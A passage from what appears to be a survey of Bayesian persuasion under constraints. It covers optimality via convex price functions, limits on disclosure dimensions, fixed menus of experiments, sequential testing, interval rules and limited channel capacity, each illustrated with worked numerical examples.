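In the prosecutor's case, assigning a price to each state proved that no investigation could do better. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that when only the posterior mean matters, the prices of states extend to a single convex function p on the space of posterior means. A rule is optimal if some convex p meets these conditions:

- p is at least W everywhere.
- p equals W at every posterior mean the rule induces.
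- p is linear across every pool, meaning that its graph over the pool is flat, though it may be tilted.

To see why, let m be the posterior mean under any disclosure rule. Her payoff E[W(m)] is at most E[p(m)], because p is never below W. By Jensen's inequality, E[p(m)] is at most E[p(ω)], which depends only on the prior. So no rule can give her more than E[p(ω)], and a rule that meets the conditions gives her exactly that.

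The test requires p to be affine across each pool of states, as well as to touch the payoff W at every posterior mean. For example, let W(x) = x² and p = W. This p is convex, and it touches W at the prior mean, which is the only posterior mean when the sender discloses nothing. But disclosing nothing is the worst rule for this payoff, and it fails the test because p curves across the single pool of all states.

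For the lobbyist on the disc of radius 1, the function p(x) = (4/27)(1 + |x|) works. It is convex, and it is linear along each radius. It is at least as high as |x|² − |x|⁴ everywhere because |x|²(1 − |x|) never exceeds 4/27, its value at |x| = 2/3. The average of p over the disc is (4/27)(1 + 2/3) = 0.247, so revealing only the direction is the best of all rules.

To find p, one can guess the set of posterior means, draw the tangent plane to W at each of them, and take the highest plane above each state. By the definition of Malamud and Schrimpf's cost, the height of that plane is W minus the lowest cost of moving the state, so their requirement that the lowest cost never be positive is the same as requiring that p never be below W. If the payoff has bounded slope and the state space is bounded, a rule can be optimal only if a suitable p exists.

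In an earlier draft, Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret p as the prices a wholesaler offers to a producer, who owns the states as raw materials and earns W from mixing them. The wholesaler wants to buy all the materials as cheaply as possible, but must offer enough that the producer prefers selling to producing. His prices have to be convex because otherwise the producer could mix materials before selling them and get more for the mixture than for its ingredients.

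### Finitely many messages and convex cells

Thin pools arise when the payoff is convex in some direction, while a yes-or-no decision leads to wide pools. In the credit example from the first section, liquidity and collateral are uniform on [0, 1], and the officer approves when their expected sum is at least 1.25. An unrestricted evaluator recommends approval whenever the sum exceeds 0.859, because the average sum above that cutoff is exactly 1.25. This rule divides the square into two convex cells, each with its own message. She wins approval with probability 0.63, compared with 0.5 if she can report only on liquidity. The price function is 0 for sums up to 0.859 and then rises steadily, reaching 1 at a sum of 1.25.

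*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2025) studies this geometry in general. A fusion is a mean-preserving contraction in any number of dimensions, and an extreme point is a fusion that is not an average of two others. At least one best rule always induces an extreme point, so the principal only needs to consider rules that do. The paper proves that an extreme point with finitely many posterior means divides the state space into convex cells. The principal never pools states from different cells, and no posterior mean within a cell is a weighted combination of the others with weights adding up to 1. With n dimensions, she therefore needs at most n + 1 messages per cell, which is two on a line and three in a plane.

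In the example with peaks at 0.4 and 0.6, the whole interval is one cell with two messages. The rule without randomization uses a pool with a gap, since states below 0.35 and above 0.85 share a message. The gap is possible because W has gradient zero at both peaks. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that if no two points have the same gradient, the principal can always do as well with convex pools. Dworczak and Kolotilin give a weaker condition that is also sufficient, and whenever it fails, a rule with non-convex pools is optimal for some prior.

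If a rule with finitely many messages is the only best one for some payoff of bounded slope, Kleiner and colleagues show that its cells, the regions where the price function is linear, form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each cell has a site and a weight, and each state belongs to the cell for which its squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. The border between two cells is perpendicular to the line joining their sites. In the credit example, two sites on the diagonal of the square, with suitable weights, produce the border at 0.859. This result shortens the principal's search, because five cells in ten dimensions can be described by 55 numbers, which are ten coordinates and one weight for each cell.

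When the receiver has finitely many actions, there is always an optimal disclosure rule with two parts. The principal divides the space into cells, and within each cell she solves an ordinary persuasion problem using the concave envelope of W over that cell. She doesn't have to check separately whether the prior allows the resulting messages.

### The platform's unique best rule

Kleiner and colleagues' bound assumes finitely many messages, but the platform sends a different message for each value of v + p, where v is product value and p now stands for the commission. Wang extends the bound to uncountably many cells, showing that a d-dimensional cell of an extreme point contains at most d + 1 posterior means. Dworczak and Kolotilin had suggested this bound but left it as an open question. For the platform, the cells are the segments on which v + p is constant, and each contains one posterior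 mean.

Wang's result about extreme points requires the edges of all the cells together to have probability zero. If the prior has a density, this is always true on a line, and it is true in a plane as long as the set of edges has a well-defined area. The condition can fail in three dimensions, where D. G. Larman constructed disjoint segments whose endpoints together have positive volume. Nobody knows whether a disclosure problem can produce such cells.

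If the prior puts extra probability on the edges, the bound on messages still holds for extreme points, but a rule can meet the bound without being an extreme point. In Wang's example, the prior puts probability 1/5 on the midpoint of each side of a square and spreads the remaining 1/5 evenly over the square. A rule that reveals each midpoint half the time and otherwise reveals nothing has only one posterior mean in each cell. But it is the average of a rule that reveals nothing and a rule that always reveals the midpoints, so it is not an extreme point.

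Wang's proof that revealing v + p is best for the platform also measures how far any other rule falls short of it. The shortfall is

¼ × (average remaining variance of v + p) + ¼ × (average squared gap between the two estimates).

Revealing the sum makes both terms zero. The matching price function is (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which exceeds the payoff x₁x₂ by (x₁ − x₂)²/4. The table applies the formula to some disclosure rules.

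| What the platform reveals | Remaining variance of v + p | Squared gap between estimates | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| Nothing | 1/6 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Product value only | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Whether v + p is above 1 | 1/18 | 0 | 1/72 |
| v + p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same loss can come from telling the customer too much about the difference, too little about the sum, or both. A platform limited to two messages still gets two thirds of the possible gain.

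### Reduction she chooses and reduction imposed on her

In these results, reducing the number of dimensions disclosed does not lower the principal's payoff, because the principal chooses the reduction from all possible rules. A one-dimensional report imposed by a regulator avoids a loss only if it allows the right shape of disclosure as well as the right number of dimensions.

In a plane, an index limit requires all states with the same weighted sum to receive the same message. These states lie on a line, and the lines for different sums are parallel. For the product payoff, the best pools are parallel only if the manifold is straight, which explains Dworczak and Kolotilin's condition for a weighted sum to be optimal. A coordinate limit forces the lines to be vertical or horizontal. The best pools slope downward wherever the manifold slopes upward, so a coordinate limit always lowers the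 platform's payoff if the manifold is a strictly increasing curve.

The table compares how much of her maximum gain the principal keeps in the three examples above when her message may depend only on the quantity in the first column. She may still disclose that quantity imprecisely.

| Message depends on | Credit evaluator | Platform | Lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-dimensional summary of any shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
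| A weighted sum, with weights she chooses | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 2 × first coordinate + second | 96% | 75% | 63% |
| First coordinate | 79% | 0% | 63% |

The evaluator loses little from the wrong weights, because 2 × liquidity + collateral is still a good guide to the sum the officer cares about. The platform is more sensitive to wrong weights, because any information about the difference between value and commission lowers its payoff.

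The weights make no difference to the lobbyist, because the disc looks the same from every direction. Any weighted sum leaves the politician's estimates on a straight line through the center, while she wants them on a circle. Her best policy with a weighted sum is to reveal its exact value when it is within 0.17 of zero (for weights of length 1) and only its sign otherwise. This gives her a payoff of 0.156, less than the 0.167 she would get from revealing everything, even though her best unrestricted message is also one-dimensional.

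The optimal disclosure rule depends on the prior, so a rule fixed by a regulator can stop being optimal when the prior changes. Suppose the platform's two features are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, and a regulator requires it to report their sum. The platform loses nothing from this requirement. If the standard deviation of commissions then doubles, the best message becomes 2v + p, and the platform gets only 80 percent of its maximum gain under the old rule. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that the linear rule is the unique optimum for an invertible quadratic payoff and any elliptical prior, a family that includes the Gaussian, so the platform cannot avoid a loss if it must keep reporting the sum.

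The optimal report can also have many more than one dimension. A platform with 20 customer types and convex purchase probabilities would want to report along a 20-dimensional surface. If the purchase probabilities are concave, the platform could do just as well with a one-dimensional report, but only if the regulator let it report the position along its own curve, which depends on the commission and on all 20 values.

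## What changes when the principal must choose from a fixed menu of experiments?

A menu of experiments drawn up by someone else limits a principal differently from a rule about which dimensions she can disclose. An experiment on the menu may depend on the whole state and still be useless to her. Suppose the prosecutor, who could reach a conviction rate of 0.6 with an investigation she designed herself, must instead pick one test from a laboratory's list. Every test always flags a guilty defendant, and the tests differ only in their false-positive rate f, the probability of flagging an innocent defendant.

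A test flags a share 0.3 + 0.7f of all defendants, and after a flag the judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7f). He convicts if this probability is at least 0.5, which means f is at most 3/7. If the test clears the defendant, the judge knows the defendant is innocent. As before, the prosecutor's gain equals the conviction rate.

| False-positive rate | Share of defendants flagged | Belief in guilt after a flag | Conviction rate |
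|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0 |

If the menu includes a test with a false-positive rate of 3/7, the restriction does not lower the prosecutor's conviction rate. If the laboratory offers only the rates 0, 0.2 and 0.5, she picks 0.2. The perfect test would lead to fewer convictions because it never flags an innocent defendant, and the test with a rate of 0.5 flags so many of them that a flag no longer persuades the judge. A more accurate test can therefore raise or lower her conviction rate. If the laboratory improves the rate of 0.5 to 0.4, her conviction rate rises from 0.44 to 0.58. If it improves the rate of 0.2 to 0.1 instead, her conviction rate falls to 0.37.

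Ball and Espin-Sanchez (2021), in *Experimental Persuasion*, compare a sender who must show the result of the experiment she picks with one who can commit to garble it, which means adding noise before the receiver sees it. If the prosecutor had the test with a rate of 0.2, she could commit to reporting a flag for 2/7 of the defendants whom the test clears. The probability of a flag for an innocent defendant would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, and the probability of conviction would again be 0.6. Garbling also works with any more accurate test, but it doesn't help with the test with a rate of 0.5, because noise never raises the judge's belief above the 0.46 that a genuine flag produces.

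Some menus list dimensions of the state instead of tests. In Bardhi's model, each item reveals one attribute exactly. In Jimenez-Martinez's *Persuasion under "Aspect-Restricted" Experimentation*, the sender chooses one of two aspects of the state and then designs experiments about it.

### Running several tests in turn

The test with a rate of 0.5 is useless to the prosecutor if she can run it only once. If she can run it twice, with independent errors, it becomes the best item on the list. An innocent defendant gets two flags with probability 0.25, so two flags occur with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. The judge's belief is then 0.63, and he convicts. (If the errors came from a fixed trait of the defendant, such as a common blood type, the second run would only repeat the first.)

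Weaker tests can do better still. A single flag from a test with a rate of 0.95 raises the judge's belief only from 0.30 to 0.31, but 17 flags in a row raise it to just above 0.5 and occur with probability 0.593. Because each flag changes the belief so little, the prosecutor can stop close to 0.5, which maximizes the chance of conviction.

*Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* gives a general treatment of a principal who can run a sequence of allowed experiments, choosing each based on the earlier results. The receiver sees every result and acts once the principal stops. The paper describes an experiment by the belief it starts from and the beliefs it can lead to, so the menu may depend on what the receiver already knows. It gives the example of a law that lets a data provider disclose a user's zip code only if enough people have the same one, since a zip code can identify someone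 in an area with few users.

Let v(μ) be her payoff if she stops at belief μ. Her best payoff with n experiments left is the highest average, over the allowed experiments at μ, of her best payoff with n − 1 left. As n grows, these payoffs rise to a limit. The paper proves that this limit is the smallest function g that is never below v and satisfies

g(μ) ≥ λ₁g(μ₁) + … + λₘg(μₘ)

for every allowed experiment that starts at μ and leads to belief μⱼ with probability λⱼ. If she may use every experiment, the inequality says that g is concave, and g is the usual concave envelope. With fewer experiments, g has to satisfy fewer inequalities and can be lower.

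Any function that meets the two conditions is an upper bound on what the principal can achieve, much like the price function in the unrestricted problem. In the earlier example with two coordinates, each 1 or −2, the receiver acts with probability 2/3 if one source reports after the other and 3/4 under unrestricted persuasion. We can use such a bound to determine whether the principal could get above 2/3 by going back and forth between the coordinates, releasing a little more about each.

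Let x and y be the receiver's probabilities that X₁ and X₂ equal 1. He acts if x + y is at least 4/3. An experiment on one coordinate changes x or y but not both, so a function g is an upper bound on the probability that he acts if it is at least 1 where he acts, at least 0 elsewhere, and concave in x for every fixed y and in y for every fixed x. It need not be concave overall. The function that equals 3xy when x or y is at most 1/3, and otherwise the smaller of x + y − 1/3 and 1, meets these conditions. It equals 2/3 at the prior, x = y = 1/2, so no sequence of reports on single coordinates, however long, can make him act with probability above 2/3.

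The paper suggests looking for such bounds among bilinear functions, which have the form c₁xy + c₂x + c₃y + c₄ and are easy to check. In this example, the best bilinear function gives a bound of 3/4, no better than the unrestricted bound. The paper also shows that no family of functions with a fixed number of parameters is enough for every problem of this kind.

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021) studies a sender who designs some experiments in a sequence while others are fixed in advance. A start-up, for example, may have to pass a venture capital firm's screening but choose its own demonstrations. Suppose a court always orders a test before the prosecutor can run one of her own design. If the court's test has a false-positive rate of 0.2, the conviction rate is 0.44, and she can't raise it because everyone the test cleared is known to be innocent. If the false-positive rate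 is 0.5, the judge believes a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 6/13, and the prosecutor's own test then leads to a conviction with probability 12/13. The court's test flags 65% of defendants, so the overall conviction rate is 0.65 × 12/13 = 0.6, the same as without the compulsory test.

### When a best sequence exists

To match her unrestricted payoff, the prosecutor must always leave the judge's belief at 0 or 0.5. Two runs of a test with a false-positive rate of 0.655 (the square root of 3/7) do this, because the belief rises from 0.30 to 0.396 after one flag and to 0.5 after two. With a rate of 0.5, the belief rises to 0.46 after one flag and 0.63 after two, which overshoots 0.5.

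*Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* turns this into a test for any menu that meets two technical conditions, which come up below. The principal can match her unrestricted payoff if and only if there is a set of intermediate beliefs, containing the prior, with an allowed experiment at each that leads only to other beliefs in the set or to the targets. (If the prior is itself a target, she can simply stop.)

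The principal may have no best sequence of experiments. For example, if the menu contains every test with a false-positive rate strictly below 3/7 and she may run only one, she can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 but never reach it. The paper rules this out by requiring the menu to be closed, so that it contains any experiment that its items approach, and by limiting the number of results an experiment can have.

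Even with a closed menu, an optimal strategy may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, the principal is paid only if the receiver becomes certain which of three states is true. Every experiment she can run first might leave the receiver with a belief that no allowed experiment can change. She can make this risk as small as she likes but not zero, so her payoff can approach 1 but never reach it. In another example, each experiment halves the receiver's expected uncertainty, so one more always helps, but the principal is paid only when she stops.

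For closed menus, the paper proves that a best sequence exists if and only if some plans with payoffs approaching the upper limit finish at a common pace. For every small probability ε, there must be a number n such that each of these plans ends within n experiments with probability at least 1 − ε. This condition holds whenever every experiment reduces the expected entropy of the receiver's belief (a standard measure of uncertainty) by at least some fixed amount δ, because the prior's entropy is limited and the principal can't keep experimenting for long. The paper justifies assuming a minimum reduction by supposing that interpreting an experiment takes the receiver some effort. He would then ignore an experiment that gave him almost no information, which could rule out the strategy of 17 weak tests.

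When the number of experiments is unlimited and a best sequence exists, there is one in which the next experiment depends only on the receiver's current belief. If the number is fixed in advance, the best choice can also depend on how many experiments remain. In an example from the paper, the principal earns 1 if the receiver ends up certain which of two states holds, and 0 otherwise. At a belief of 1/3 or 2/3, she can run a slow test or a fast one. The slow test makes him certain half the time and otherwise moves him to the other of these two beliefs, where she can test again. The fast test makes him certain two thirds of the time and otherwise leaves him at 1/2, where she has no tests. With a fixed number of tests, she does best to use the slow one until the last round and then the fast one, which earns her 2/3 on average with one test, 5/6 with two and 11/12 with three. With no limit,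 she does best to always use the slow one, which earns her 1.

### Classes of experiments that are closed under composition

A class of experiments is closed under composition if running one member and then another, which may depend on the first result, is always equivalent to running a single member. The laboratory's list of rates 0, 0.2 and 0.5 is not closed, because running the 0.5 test twice is equivalent to a test with a rate of 0.25. The list becomes closed once it includes every sequence of its tests. A coordinate limit that allows only experiments on liquidity gives a closed class, because any two such experiments are equivalent to one. A rule that allows testing either liquidity or collateral, but not both, does not give a closed class.

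Yang and Yang (2026) show in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that closed classes of experiments keep much of the simplicity of unrestricted persuasion. A second experiment never helps, because the class already contains the combination of the two. The principal's best payoff is the value at the prior of an envelope, which is the smallest function at or above v that no experiment in the class can raise on average. She gains from disclosure exactly when the envelope exceeds v at the prior, and a best experiment leads only to beliefs where the envelope equals v.

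The same envelope works for every prior. By contrast, Doval and Skreta study constraints on an average over posteriors, where one must adjust v by multipliers that depend on the prior before taking the envelope. Yang and Yang prove that closure under composition is both necessary and sufficient for a single envelope of this kind.

The envelope need not be concave or even continuous. The table shows what the prosecutor can achieve at different priors if her only test has a rate of 0.5 but she may repeat it.

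| Prior belief in guilt | Flags needed to convict | Conviction rate, repeated test | Conviction rate, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The fixed menu does not lower the conviction rate at priors of 0.2 and 1/3, because a whole number of flags raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5. Just below 1/3, the judge needs a second flag to convict, and the conviction rate drops from 0.667 to about 0.5.

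Yang and Yang find that a principal with fewer experiments to choose from will, if anything, reveal more, unless the limit is "value-eliminating". A limit is value-eliminating if, at some prior where the principal would gain from unrestricted persuasion, it removes all of that gain. If the limit is not value-eliminating, then wherever the best unrestricted experiment is unique, the best constrained one is never strictly less informative. When there are only two states, it is always at least as informative.

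If the limit on experiments is not value-eliminating, the constrained principal does not choose a less informative experiment than an unrestricted principal would. A less informative experiment would sometimes end at a belief where an unrestricted principal could still gain by continuing. The constrained principal could gain there too, so she would not stop. With the repeated test and a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor leaves the judge with a belief of 0 or 0.63, instead of the 0 or 0.5 she would choose without the limit. The judge's verdict is then right with probability 0.825 instead of 0.7. The result also covers a researcher who collects observations one at a time and chooses when to stop, because such stopping rules are closed under composition.

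Yang and Yang's example of a value-eliminating limit is a privacy law. A doctor wants an insurance company to cover a patient, who may be genetically prone to cancer, exposed to chemicals, or healthy. The insurer gains −1, 0 or 1 from covering these types, respectively, so it covers the patient if "healthy" is at least as likely as "genetically prone". The law forbids the doctor to reveal anything about genetic risk, so no message can change the insurer's belief about that risk.

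| Prior: prone, exposed, healthy | Covered with no message | Covered under the privacy law | Covered under unrestricted persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the first row, an unrestricted doctor pools the healthy and exposed patients with half of the genetically prone ones. Under the law, the probability of genetic risk stays at 0.4, so the insurer needs the probability of "healthy" to reach 0.4. That is twice its prior, so the doctor can produce it half the time. In the second row, the probability of genetic risk stays at 0.6, so the probability of "healthy" can't exceed 0.4 and never reaches the required 0.6.

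This limit forbids information about one dimension instead of permitting information about only one. It is closed under composition, and the envelope is easy to find by fixing the probability of genetic risk and taking the ordinary concave envelope over the remaining beliefs.

### A minimum and a maximum amount of information

A regulator may set bounds on disclosure instead of listing experiments. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) studies a principal whose payoff depends on the posterior mean of a one-dimensional state. The principal must disclose at least as much as one given rule and no more than another. One rule is more informative than another here if its distribution of posterior means is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. The minimum could come from a disclosure law, and the maximum from the cost of producing information.

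If the menu sets only an upper limit on informativeness, the usual methods still apply, with the distribution of posterior means under the most informative permitted experiment replacing the prior. A lower limit makes the problem harder because it rules out some kinds of pooling.

Augias and Uhe solve the case where the principal's payoff is S-shaped, convex up to some point and concave above it. Without bounds, she fully reveals states below a cutoff and pools all states above it. They prove that a stricter minimum raises the cutoff, so she also reveals more of the low states.

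For example, let the state be uniform on [0, 1] and the payoff be 3m² − 2m³ when the posterior mean is m. This payoff is convex below 1/2 and concave above. Revealing everything and revealing nothing both give an expected payoff of 0.5.

| Required disclosure | States revealed exactly | States pooled | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.526 |
| Whether the state is above 0.2 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.526 |
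| Whether the state is above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.516 |
| Whether the state is above 0.8 | Below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1 | 0.505 |

Requiring the principal to say whether the state is above 0.2 doesn't reduce her gain, because she would reveal that anyway. If she has to say whether it is above 0.8, she loses four fifths of her gain. She also starts revealing states between 0.25 and 0.35, although the requirement only separates states above 0.8 from those below. A low state is worth adding to a pool only if the pool's average is high enough. The requirement removes states above 0.8 from the main pool and lowers its average from 0.625 to 0.525, so the lowest states in it are no longer worth pooling.

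Even without any requirement, the best rule in this example divides the states into ranges that can be described in one sentence, though the best rule can be much stranger with other payoffs.

### Rules that may report only an interval

*Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school that turns students' averages, uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, into letter grades. One company hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and a less attractive one hires those with at least 40. The school earns 1 for each student the better company hires and 0.9 for each student the other hires. If the school reveals nothing, every student goes to the less attractive company and the school earns 0.9 per student.

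The school's best rule gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5 and a B to everyone else. A students then average 80 and B students average 40, and the school earns 0.925. No real school would give its worst students an A. If each grade must cover a single range, the best rule gives an A above 80 and a B below, which earns 0.92. This restriction reduces the school's gain by a fifth.

Chen and colleagues define the "price of explainability" as the worst-case ratio of the payoff from interval rules to the payoff from unrestricted rules, where both may use the same number of messages and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a one-dimensional state with a continuous prior that covers the whole interval, they prove that this ratio is exactly 1/2, so interval rules always earn at least half the unrestricted payoff, and in some cases barely more.

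The proof starts from the earlier result that, when the states lie on a line, some optimal rule divides them into intervals and sends at most two messages in each. For the message in each interval that contributes more to the payoff, there is always a subinterval at one end with the same posterior mean and at least the same probability. The new rule sends one message on that subinterval and another, whose payoff can't be negative, on the rest. It therefore keeps at least half the payoff without using more messages.

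*No Extra Signals Needed* gives an example in which a two-message interval rule loses almost half of the principal's unrestricted payoff. The state is uniform on [0, 1], and the principal earns 1 if the posterior mean is exactly 0.26 or 0.74 and 0 otherwise. Without restrictions, she can send one message for states between 0.01 and 0.51 and another for the rest, and always earn 1. An interval rule with two messages has a single threshold. A threshold of 0.52 gives the lower interval a mean of 0.26, and a threshold of 0.48 gives the upper interval a mean of 0.74. No threshold does both, so she earns at most 0.52, the probability of either interval.

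A third message nearly removes the loss here. The principal can use the intervals from 0 to 0.52 and from 0.52 to 0.96, which have the right means, and waste only the last 0.04. The paper proves that with a uniform prior the worst-case ratio is 1/2 for two messages and 2/3 for three or more. Chen and colleagues had proved the 2/3 ratio for general payoffs only when the interval rule had 50% more messages than the unrestricted one, and had left open whether it needed the extra messages.

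The proof handles all the messages at once, because the number of intervals is fixed and a choice in one part of the line uses up messages needed elsewhere. It constructs a random set of non-overlapping intervals, each centered on one of the posterior means of the unrestricted rule. On average, the interval around each mean is at least two thirds as long as the probability of that mean, so at least one interval rule earns at least two thirds of the original payoff. The ratio can't be higher. If the payoff is 1 at means of 1/3 and 2/3 and 0 elsewhere, the unrestricted principal earns 1 and the best interval rule earns only 2/3.

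These guarantees apply to the principal's payoff, not to the gain over disclosing nothing. Suppose that in the last example a posterior mean of 1/2 yields a payoff of 2/3. The principal then earns 2/3 by disclosing nothing, 2/3 with the best interval rule, and 1 without the restriction. The restriction removes the whole gain, even though the ratio of payoffs is 2/3. For convex, concave and S-shaped payoffs, interval rules achieve the same payoff as unrestricted persuasion, as Chen and colleagues note from earlier work.

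Chen and colleagues prove that computing the best interval rule is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. When payoffs are reasonably well behaved, a fast algorithm can find an interval rule that earns at least half the unrestricted payoff.

### Regions in several dimensions

With m dimensions, convex regions naturally take the place of intervals. Chen and colleagues show that a rule that divides the states into convex regions and sends one message for each can earn at least 1/(m + 1) of the unrestricted payoff, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The argument is the same as in one dimension, except that a region may now have up to m + 1 messages, of which the rule keeps only the best. The guarantee is one third for two dimensions and less than 0.5% for two hundred.

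A regulator may insist on something even simpler, such as a separate range for each dimension, which makes the regions rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. For a uniform prior, Chen and colleagues find a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of messages but shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also show that this exponential loss is unavoidable in the worst case.

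The loss can be modest in two dimensions. In the credit example, the evaluator's best rule is a single cutoff on the sum of the two scores, which wins approval with probability 0.63. The regions on either side of the cutoff are convex, so she can still use this rule if she is limited to convex regions. If she may only set a minimum for each score and recommend applicants who meet both, her best minimum is 0.25 for each. The expected sum among those who pass is then exactly the 1.25 the officer requires, and she wins approval with probability 0.56, compared with 0.5 if she reports on liquidity alone.

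## What changes when the receiver's attention or the channel is limited?

So far, a rule has decided what the principal may disclose, and the receiver has taken in everything she sent. In this section, the principal may use the whole state and choose which dimensions to report, but some of the information may not get through. The channel may be noisy or narrow, the receiver may need effort to process the information, or he may attend to one topic and overlook the rest. The principal has to account for these limits when she decides what to send.

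### A narrow or noisy channel

In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) study a firm that wants investors to finance its projects. Each project is independently good or bad with equal probability. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 from a bad one, so they finance a project if they think it is good with probability at least 7/8. With no limit on communication, the firm recommends every good project and a seventh of the bad ones, and investors finance 4/7 of all projects.

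Now suppose the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it reports only on the first project, investors approve 2/7 of all projects. It does better to send "yes" whenever both projects are good, never when both are bad, and with probability 1/6 when exactly one is good. "Yes" then has probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. After a "yes", each project is good with probability 7/8, so investors approve both. They therefore approve 1/3 of all projects, the most the firm can achieve with two projects and one message.

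Larger batches do better still. Le Treust and Tomala find the limit with the tools of information theory. The entropy of a belief p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the receiver assigns probability p to one of two possible states, the entropy H(p) is 1 bit at p = 1/2 and 0 when the receiver is certain. The information in a message is the average amount by which it lowers entropy, and a channel's capacity is the most information that one use of it can carry. A noiseless yes-or-no channel has a capacity of 1 bit. If noise flips the message with probability ε, the capacity is 1 − H(ε).

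Let C be the capacity available per project. The principal solves the usual problem with one extra condition:

When the channel has capacity C, the sender's value at prior μ is V(μ, C) = the largest value of Σ λₘ v(μₘ), subject to Σ λₘ μₘ = μ and Σ λₘ H(μₘ) ≥ H(μ) − C. Here λₘ is the probability of message m, μₘ is the receiver's posterior after that message, v(μₘ) is the sender's expected payoff at that posterior, and H is entropy. The first constraint, which also applies in unconstrained persuasion, requires the posteriors to average to the prior. The second limits the expected reduction in entropy to C.

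The extra condition is that the receiver's posteriors can't be too precise on average. Le Treust and Tomala prove that the principal can never get more than V per project, but can get as close to V as she likes by handling enough projects together. The upper bound holds because the receiver can't learn more about the projects than the channel carries. To approach the bound, the principal decides what she would like to say about each project and encodes the whole list as one long string. By Shannon's coding theorems, the receiver can recover nearly all of the list from the string, even if noise has corrupted parts of it.

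With a capacity of half a bit per project, the firm leaves investors believing that the projects they approve are good with probability 7/8 and that the rest are good with probability 0.095. An unrestricted firm would make them certain that the rejected projects are bad, but that certainty uses capacity without leading to more approvals.

Noise is a more serious problem for a single project. If the channel flips a message with probability 1/4, one message can't raise the investors' belief above 3/4, so they approve nothing. If the firm instead sends two messages about one project, both are favorable with probability 5/16 and raise the belief to 0.9. But that leaves no message for the other project, so investors approve only 0.156 of projects on average. Coding many projects together raises this share to almost 0.298.

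| Channel | Capacity per project (bits) | Largest share approved | Value of an extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy message per project | 0.19 | 0.298 | 1.12 |
| One clear message per two projects | 0.50 | 0.519 | 0.41 |
| Any channel with at least 0.69 bits | 0.69 or more | 0.571 | 0 |

The last column gives the shadow price, the rate at which the share approved rises with capacity. Le Treust and Tomala show that V is also what the principal gets if her payoff falls by t for each bit she sends beyond the capacity, at the t that is worst for her. For a given t, she takes the ordinary concave envelope of v + tH. The firm's best unrestricted rule carries 0.69 bits per project, so capacity beyond that does not raise the share approved.

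The firm with half a bit per project keeps 91 percent of its unrestricted payoff. It would keep 50 percent if a rule allowed it to report on only half of its projects. Unlike that rule, the capacity limit lets the firm choose what to say about every project.

### Each constraint acts like an extra state

Doval and Skreta extend this method to any number of constraints, provided that each requires the average of some function g over the posteriors to be at least, or exactly, a given number γ. The capacity limit is the case where g is entropy and γ is the prior's entropy minus the capacity C.

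Suppose each constraint requires the average of some function g of the receiver's belief to be at least γ, or exactly γ. The constrained problem can then be turned into an ordinary persuasion problem with one extra state for each constraint. Each message carries an extra number for each constraint, which can be at most g at the receiver's belief for an inequality and must equal g for an equality. These numbers must average to γ, just as the beliefs must average to the prior. The principal's best payoff is the concave envelope in this larger space. Ordinary persuasion never needs more posteriors than states, so with N states and K constraints the principal needs at most N + K. An inequality that doesn't bind adds nothing to this count.

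The sender sometimes needs the extra posterior. In a second example from Le Treust and Tomala, exactly one of two projects is good, and the investors may finance either. Without a limit, the firm tells them which one is good, and they always invest. With the noisy channel above, a firm that induces only two beliefs gets investment with probability 0.298. If it adds a third message that leaves the investors at their prior of 1/2, it can induce beliefs of 7/8 and 1/8 that the first project is good, with probability 0.207 each, which raises the probability of investment to 0.413. The investors don't invest after the third message, but it uses no capacity because it doesn't change their belief.

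The extra posterior can also lead to mistakes when someone solves the problem by putting a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. Doval and Skreta give an example with two equally likely states. In one version, the principal gets 1 if the receiver's belief in the first state is at least 2/3, 0.25 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 if it is lower. She must keep the belief between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive, with probability at least 0.9.

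- If the price of the constraint is below 0.5, she chooses beliefs of 0 and 2/3. This would earn her 0.75, but it keeps the belief in the required range only three quarters of the time.
- If the price is above 0.5, she chooses 1/3 and 2/3. This always satisfies the constraint and earns her 0.625.
- At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between these rules and any mixture of them. The best mixture that satisfies the constraint induces beliefs of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and earns her 0.675.

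The price gives the right payoff, but the rule that achieves it needs more than two posteriors, the number that suffices in ordinary persuasion with two states. Doval and Skreta prove that a suitable price exists under Slater's condition, which for inequalities means that some disclosure rule satisfies them strictly. Dworczak and Kolotilin include these prices in their story of the wholesaler and the producer by treating each constraint as a factor of production in fixed supply. The wholesaler has to offer a price for it as well as for the raw materials.

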